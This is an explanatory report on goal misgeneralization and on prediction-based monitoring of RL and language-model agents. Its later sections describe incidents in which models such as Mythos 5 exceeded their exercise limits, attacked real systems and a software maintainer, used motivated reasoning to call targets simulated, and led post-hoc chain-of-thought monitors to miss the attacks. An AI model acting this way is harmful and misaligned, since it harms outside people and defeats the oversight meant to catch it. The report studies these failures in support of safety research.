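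An agent can therefore pursue a wrong goal competently without producing a transition gap. In CoinRun a gap can appear, but how late it comes depends on whether the failure is passing the coin or running out of time. Suppose the agent passes the coin at step 100 and reaches the wall at step 200. An alarm at the wall comes 100 steps after the agent passes the coin, but 800 steps before the level times out at step 1,000. If the agent can still walk back to the coin, 800 steps is enough time to help it.

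### A successor feature for the coin

One reply is that the engineer should track the coin explicitly. The agent could learn a successor feature, ψ, for touching the coin, where the feature φ is 1 when the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise. If the agent expects to touch the coin and then runs past it, the prediction error should expose the mistake.

In CoinRun, however, the agent already has this feature under another name. The coin is the only source of reward and is worth 10, so the value of a state is exactly ten times the expected discounted number of coins:

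V(s) = 10 ψ(s)

A network that learned ψ from the same levels would have the same targets as the critic, divided by ten, so it would probably make the same mistake of linking the coin with the wall. Passing a coin in the middle of a level would then produce no error, and the error at the wall would be only 0.999 × 1 − 1 = −0.001 per step. Separate predictions for each future step would make the error at the wall clearer, but it would not appear any sooner.

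To get an earlier warning, the engineer could keep the policy fixed and learn ψ on levels with coins in many places. ψ could then predict that this policy will run past a particular coin. The prediction would be right, so there would be no expectation gap, but anyone who knew that the coin mattered could treat a low number as a warning. Simulating the policy in an accurate copy of the level would give the same warning.

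An engineer who has such levels can also train the agent on them. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. The successor feature is therefore most useful when retraining is impractical.

### Asking an expert for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

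They first tried five signals based on the numbers from which the agent picks its action. The agent asked for help in these cases:

- The probability of its most likely action was low.
- The raw score of its highest-scoring action, before conversion to a probability, was low.
- The probability of the action it had actually picked was low.
- The raw score of the action it had picked was low.
- The entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was high.

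They set the thresholds using the original training levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile means the agent would have asked for help in 20% of training steps. They then compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help, because the value of an expert's time varies between applications.

The agent collected more coins with each of the five signals than with no help, even when it asked very rarely, and the signals did not differ significantly. But it mostly asked when it was at the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the real difference from training.

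Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had little practice at choosing actions at the wall, because in training the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside it. Its action probabilities could therefore be uncertain there even if no prediction had failed.

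When the threshold was set at a given percentile of the training steps, the agent asked for help in almost exactly the same percentage of test steps. The agent was therefore about as uncertain overall in the changed levels as in the familiar ones. An engineer who checked only how often it asked for help would have seen almost no sign of the shift.

### Random requests did as well or better

The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, a detector based on the agent's observations. It trains a network to map familiar observations to points inside a small sphere, and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw image, and the other used the agent's features, meaning the activations in the second-to-last layer of its network.

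The version with the agent's features did clearly better than the five action signals, and the version with raw images did only slightly better. With the features, the agent asked for help throughout the level, not just at the end, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle.

They also tested an agent that asks for help with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than the five action signals and about as well as Deep-SVDD. This recalls the clock that outperformed a real robot monitor by sounding an alarm after a fixed time.

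Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early. Suppose the agent spends 20 steps near the coin and asks for help at random in 10% of steps. It then has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of asking at least once near the coin. A signal that responds mainly to the wall could instead trigger the same number of requests after the agent has passed the coin.

The experiment therefore shows that expert help can reduce goal misgeneralization, but not that the agent's uncertainty is a good guide to when it needs help. It tests transition monitors only indirectly, because none of the signals came from comparing a predicted next state with the actual one. There seems to be no published test of a forward-model monitor on CoinRun levels with misplaced coins.

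### Two policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, these policies chose only whether to use the first agent's action or the expert's. One received the raw image and the other the first agent's features. An engineer would not normally have access to the test levels, so the two policies serve as a benchmark rather than a practical method.

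| Input to the policy | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| First agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy with the raw image consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy with the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. In many levels the coin was on a ledge, so this worked well even without information about the coin's location.

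### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was, so the network could earn the reward without representing the coin separately. Chung and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their Sokoban agents' inner states didn't help predict visits to a blue tile. If Trinh and colleagues are right, no detector that reads only these features can identify a misplaced coin.

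The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the behaviour of a second policy trained on the features. That policy learned a strategy based on ledges that beat even the expert, so training put little pressure on it to detect a faint trace of the coin. The difference between 6.1% and 13.4% is also inconclusive. The policy might ask less when a coin is present because the features contain some information about the coin, or because steps with and without a coin differ in other ways, such as how many ledges are nearby.

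Langosco and colleagues found evidence both for and against the explanation. The coin had no discernible effect on their critic's average value, which supports it. But their agent missed the visible coin less often than they estimated an agent would miss an invisible one, which suggests that the coin had some influence on what the agent did. In their maps of which pixels most affect the critic's value, the end wall appeared more important than the coin, but they say the coin might still matter somewhat. These were different agents from the one that Trinh and colleagues trained, so the networks may differ.

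Probes would test the explanation more directly. Researchers could train a probe on each layer of the agent's network to predict where a randomly placed coin is. If the coin's position were readable from an early layer but not from the last ones, the network would be discarding the information, and a monitor could read it from the early layer. If the position were not readable from any layer, the monitor would have to get it from the image.

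Even an agent that represents the coin clearly might not ask for help. It could have no tendency to pursue the coin and run past it with complete confidence.

### Targets that an agent cannot reach

Some wrong goals do produce a gap that a monitor can detect. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies planning agents that set their own targets, such as a position to reach on the way to the final goal. The network that generates these targets sometimes proposes one that the agent can never reach.

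Their main test is a grid world where the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, while avoiding lava. The agent can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state where it doesn't have it. The generator proposed such temporarily unreachable states about 5% of the time. Another 3% or so of its targets were impossible to reach from anywhere, such as a position surrounded by lava.

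Zhao and colleagues added a separate network, the evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target g from a state s:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D is zero once the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends first. For an unreachable target, repeated updates push the estimate towards infinity. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so it can also estimate the chance of reaching the target within, say, ten steps.

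The training data matter as much as the formula. If the evaluator learned only from targets the agent had reached, it would have no examples of impossible ones, so Zhao and colleagues also trained it on targets from the generator and on states from other episodes of the same task.

With the evaluator added, two existing planning agents, Skipper and LEAP, chose unreachable targets less often and did better on unfamiliar levels. The improvement is especially important for LEAP because it plans a chain of targets, and one impossible target spoils the whole chain.

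This check compares what the agent plans to reach with what it can reach, so it can give a warning before the agent moves. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, says that rejecting unreachable targets also reduces goal misgeneralization. But Zhao adds that the work did not start from that perspective, and that better estimates of what is reachable also improve the agent's capabilities. The experiments don't separate the two effects. An agent that heads for an impossible position on its way to the monster still has the right final goal but is mistaken about how to get there.

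The evaluator would not help the CoinRun agent. The right-hand wall is easy to reach, so a target there would pass the check. The method detects a wrong target only if the target is also infeasible. It also needs an agent that produces explicit targets, which an ordinary model-free agent does not do.

### Later work on when to ask

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the study of help requests to 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot arms. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for each step under the expert's control, and varied the size of that penalty. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well, and no method performed best in more than three environments.

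They also trained request policies on the test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire helpful uncertainty information that a request policy can easily extract.

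This supports the earlier finding about internal signals, but not the claim about the coin. In the new benchmark, the CoinRun agent trains on easy levels and faces hard ones, but the coin stays by the wall. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether agents ask for help when a task is too hard for them. In a few environments, simple signals came close to the best policy. One was a grid world with deadly lava, where the agent was confident on safe ground and uncertain near the edge.

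In two papers from 2026, an agent gets expert help while learning to drive. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, an expert takes over for a short time when the agent's predicted "fear" exceeds an adaptive threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the agent asks for advice when it is uncertain, follows the expert for several steps, and must then drive alone for a while. These longer periods of help address a limitation that Trinh and colleagues acknowledge in their set-up, where each request brought only one action. But an agent that confidently pursued the wrong goal might never trigger either mechanism.

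Armstrong and colleagues had tried a request about the goal instead of the next action. Their method, ACE, collected images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward information. It then produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of both functions, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42%.

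This makes good use of a person's time because a single answer applies to every later level. A state where the two candidate functions disagree, such as one with a coin in the middle of a level, would also be a good place for an alarm. The paper does not test such an alarm. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds the candidates.

### Looking for the wrong goal before deployment

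An engineer can also look for the ambiguity in the training levels. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) studied a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the upper right corner. They gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo examples of the mouse's behaviour in training and asked how the mouse might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the model's answer included the problem that nothing distinguished the cheese from its location. They had prompted the model to look for problems of this kind, and its answers also listed other possible flaws, so an engineer would still have to decide which ones to test.

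Another option is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study in which the policy is a decision tree. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava never moves. A person can check whether any rule in the tree refers to the goal's position. If none does, the agent can't be using that position to choose its moves. This check can be done before deployment and needs no alarm, but a tree that plays CoinRun from images would be much harder to read.

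*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training procedures and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Reliable predictions would let researchers anticipate a wrong goal without taking measurements during use.

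*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the intended and wrong goals reward different behavior in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average return. If training guarantees only that the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible, the wrong goal can survive when α is no larger than ε.

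In CoinRun, an agent that misses about 41% of randomly placed coins would lose only 0.8% of its average reward if 2% of training levels had such coins. Yet Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement at 2%, so the outcome the theorem describes is possible but not guaranteed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets there. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret in exactly the levels where it runs past the coin, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return for any mix of the levels considered. In their grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though some agents still pursued the wrong goal.

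Measuring regret exposes the failure even when measuring transition errors may not, because regret compares returns instead of movements. But it requires a reliable reward for the intended goal, and levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. If the coin is beside the wall in every level available before deployment, an agent that runs to the wall has zero regret. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest methods such as asking an expert for help.

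## Language-model agents that predict the results of their actions

Researchers had to study the CoinRun agent's moves, values and activations to learn what it expected. An agent built on a large language model also writes text. It usually writes some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it makes a tool call, such as a web search or a computer command. It then reads the tool's output before taking the next step.

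Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completed tasks without giving them an explicit model of how their tools behave. In that sense, many of them are model-free. But a language model has already learned a lot about computers and websites from text, and it can state a prediction in words, for example that a command will free three gigabytes of disk space. An engineer can compare this prediction with the tool's output, but it is harder to show that the agent acts on the prediction.

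### Checking a prediction against the reply

Suppose an agent has to repair a server with a full disk. It writes a prediction that deleting an old log folder will free 3 GB, deletes the folder and checks the disk. If the disk is still full, an engineer can see which prediction failed. A temporal-difference error would show only that the outcome was worse than the agent's value estimates implied.

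Scoring many such predictions automatically is harder. Some, such as "This should help," are too vague to be wrong. An agent that predicts only obvious outcomes will have high accuracy, but that accuracy is little evidence of how well it would predict the results of its other steps. Replies also contain details that nobody could predict. An agent that correctly predicts a successful download shouldn't lose credit for failing to predict that the terminal would report 32,841 downloaded objects.

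The reply also comes after the action. A wrong prediction about a search result only wastes a step, but if the agent wrongly predicts that a database has a backup and then deletes the database, the warning comes too late to prevent the loss. To get an earlier warning, the engineer could have a second model predict the reply before the agent acts, and hold back the action if the two predictions disagree.

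### A language model that simulates tools

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, built a model that could play this second role. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls it a language world model. It computes

predicted reply = f( instructions, replies so far, actions so far )

where the actions include the one the agent has just chosen. The model covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, software projects and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the size of the data that the script will run out of memory, then produce the error message.

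To score the model, the team recorded five leading language models working on nine existing benchmarks. A judge compares each predicted reply with the real one and rates the prediction on five dimensions. Fixed rules check selected points that have only one right answer. The team's model significantly outperformed existing frontier models on this test.

Like the forward models that monitor robots, a separate world model doesn't show what the agent itself expected. But an engineer can control the world model with written instructions. One instruction specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, where an installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. The Qwen Team uses such instructions to expose weaknesses in agents during training. An engineer could also use them to test a monitor, by having the world model return a result that contradicts the agent's stated prediction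 at a known step.

In a second approach, the team trains one network to predict replies and then trains the same network as an agent. This improved its results on seven agent benchmarks. Because the same weights produce the predictions and the actions, the predictions are more likely to be the agent's own expectations. The team suggests that predicting the next state can become a habit of thought, like reflection but directed at the future.

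The benchmark results alone don't show that the agent consults its predictions. The team points out that predicting replies also exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the handling of long texts, any of which could make a better agent. The team argues that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do no worse than one that can't. In practice, it can do worse if it trusts a wrong prediction and rejects an action that would have worked.

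### Diplomacy plans that other players spoil

A computer usually responds to the same command in the same way, but people are less predictable. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. A rules engine can work out the next board position from any set of orders, so researchers can also check plans that nobody played.

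The models had to predict the next board, either from every player's orders or from only one player's. Ni and colleagues counted how often the models predicted the whole board correctly. They also computed an F1 score for individual units, which gives credit for a partly correct board.

| Predictor | Whole board right, all orders known | Whole board right, own orders only | Unit F1, all orders known | Unit F1, own orders only |
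|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on past games | 65.1% | 20.8% | 97.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol, without fine-tuning | 40.5% | 7.5% | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| Assume every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Leave the board unchanged | 1.7% | 1.7% | 81.5 | 81.5 |

An F1 of 84.3 is only 2.8 points higher than the score from predicting that the board will not change (81.5). In movement phases, when units compete for territory, the fine-tuned model predicted 30.8% of boards correctly when given all the orders and 1.8% when given only its own. Larger models, more data and longer histories did not close this gap.

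Ni and colleagues split the prediction into two parts:

P(board | own orders) = sum over the others' orders of P(others' orders) × P(board | all orders)

Both probabilities also depend on the game so far. The first concerns what the other players will do, and the second concerns the rules. Suppose an army moves into an empty province, and a rival army of equal strength tries to enter the same province 40% of the time. When both try, neither gets in, so the move succeeds 60% of the time. A model that applies the rules perfectly but predicts that the rival will stay put gives the move a 100% chance of success. A plan that needs three such moves works about 22% of the time if the rivals decide independently.

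The language models overestimated how well their plans would succeed. They were also less helpful in choosing between actions when they were given only the agent's own orders.

Choosing the plan with the best predicted result can make such overestimates worse, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose every plan really gains one supply centre on average, and the model's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans will have an average predicted gain of about 2.5 centres, and the best-looking of 100 about 3.5, but the real gain will still average 1. The predicted gain rises because a longer search finds plans with larger overestimates.

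The size of the gap also depends on how much the other participants affect the outcome. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, the task was to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Without the other traders' orders, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 60.2%. Ni and colleagues explain the small drop by saying that the agent's own large order may drive the price.

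A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the fine-tuned model predicted the wrong Diplomacy board would do so on 79% of turns, although the rules never change. The two conditions suggest a better check, which is to give the model the other players' orders once they are public and ask for the same prediction again. If the new prediction is right, the model understood the rules but misjudged the players. If it is still wrong, the model may have learned a rule badly, or a rule may have changed.

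### Training on wrong predictions

Prediction errors can also be used for training. The simplest method, fine-tuning, treats a recorded reply as the correct answer and adjusts the network to make that reply more probable. The loss for one reply is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave it. A reply with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the least probable replies change the network most.

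Ni and colleagues trained models this way on 20,000 transitions in each setting. Given all orders, the small model Qwen3-1.7B then predicted 59.7% of Diplomacy boards exactly. The same network predicted 32.0% when it was trained on the same transitions but started from random weights, with no earlier training on text.

The Qwen Team similarly starts with recorded actions and responses from terminals, phones and other environments. It then fine-tunes the model to reason about the next state before predicting it. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on a judge's rating of the prediction and a set of fixed rules.

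A predictive model can also help train an agent even when it isn't accurate enough to plan with. Ni and colleagues found that simulated games still helped agents learn, as did starting an agent from a network trained to predict. But none of these methods directly trains an agent to abandon a plan when its prediction fails.

### Does the stated prediction drive the action?

An agent's actions may not follow from what it writes. Its chain of thought may leave out something that influenced an action, or justify a choice the network would have made anyway. When an agent is asked what it expects, its answer can also depend on how the question is worded.

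Researchers can test whether an agent's stated belief affects its actions by editing what the agent reads and letting it continue, much as changing the Sokoban agent's activations provided a causal test for the probes. Suppose an agent attacks a computer and writes that the computer is simulated. Researchers add evidence that it is real and run the agent again from the same point. If the agent now writes that the computer is real and stops, the belief probably mattered. If it writes that the computer is real and attacks anyway, the attack did not depend on the stated belief. If it still writes that the computer is simulated, the correction failed and the test does not show whether the belief mattered.

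Researchers ran tests of this kind after several cybersecurity incidents in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each began as an exercise in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and the model broke into real systems.

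During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the tool replies from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It described the reply as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether it was real or simulated in 27%.

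In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

### Correcting the belief

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as before. The attack therefore did not depend on the model ruling out a real target.

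When Anthropic inserted a stronger correction, stating unambiguously that the target was a live computer on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An agent that has only become less sure it is in a simulation may therefore carry on until it has no room for doubt. The belief that it is in a simulation still plays some role, but a much smaller one than the model's reasoning suggested.

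The results for another model, used only inside Anthropic, are more consistent with the belief affecting what the model did. In the original run, the model recognized a real company and stopped attacking. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. They then inserted a sentence at the start of its reasoning. The model backed off every time when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the reasoning had some effect, but far too little to explain the result. The sentence stating that the situation was real may also have worked partly as a hint to stop.

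Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The table gives the share of replays in which the model then interacted with the company's systems.

| What Anthropic added | Only looked at pages or data | Acted more intrusively |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
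| A notice that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Correcting the model's belief about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already believed it was. A test that only added evidence that the company was real would have suggested that this model didn't respond to evidence at all. The operator's message is weaker evidence than the notice because it gives an order as well as information.

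The timing of a correction matters too. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and stopped in 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

### The replay at the UK AI Security Institute

In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, deliberately allowed internet access during a test of cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, the model targeted a maintainer of a public software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world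 harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account. In long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers returned to the point before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the tools. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

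When the researchers added about four of the 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays.

In Anthropic's replay, by contrast, one clear line stopped the same model. The results may differ because the incidents were different, but the position of the correction may also matter. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put their additions in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders about scope lost much of their effect after a few turns. Testing the same correction in both positions would show whether position matters.

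The additions also may not have corrected the belief the model was using. Järviniemi and colleagues measured the belief with separate questions, and in some replays the model's reasoning still described the maintainer as simulated, even when the summary clearly contradicted this. The model may therefore have given one answer when asked and relied on another while working. If so, the unchanged attack rate doesn't prove that the belief had no influence, but it does show that the model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to what it will do.

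Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), which may be why it behaved well.

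The same concern applies to a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried the attack to its final stage in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, so its result is easier to interpret.

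### When the plan shapes the belief

If correcting an agent's belief doesn't change its plan, the agent may hold the belief because of the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file written for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from a drive to complete the task, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

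Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%, even though the model had been collecting evidence that the internet was real. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question included a promise that no operator would read the answer (27% of cases, compared with 13%).

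Tools that translate a network's activations into words gave weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because such translations can include things that the activations don't represent.

### What a monitor could have compared

A monitor that checked each stated prediction against the next tool reply might have found few mismatches. A real website and a perfect imitation return the same page, so an agent can predict the reply correctly while holding a false belief about whether the website is real. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Its skill carried over to the real internet, just as the CoinRun agent's skill carried over to levels where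 the coin had been moved.

A model's chain of thought can also mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested monitors that review finished runs and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. At AISI, the first sign of trouble was unusual data leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*, and by then the agents had already acted.

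Anthropic's comparison with separate copies of Mythos 5 suggests another kind of alarm. A fresh copy of the model, which has no plan to justify, could judge each tool reply while the agent works, and an alarm could sound when its judgements keep differing from the agent's. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model reached the real internet at about action 30 and carried out its planned attack at about action 1,400. An alarm within the first hundred actions would have come about 1,300 actions before the attack. Anthropic used the comparison only to explain the incident afterwards. Relying on it as an alarm would first require measuring how often a fresh copy mistakes a good simulation for the real internet.
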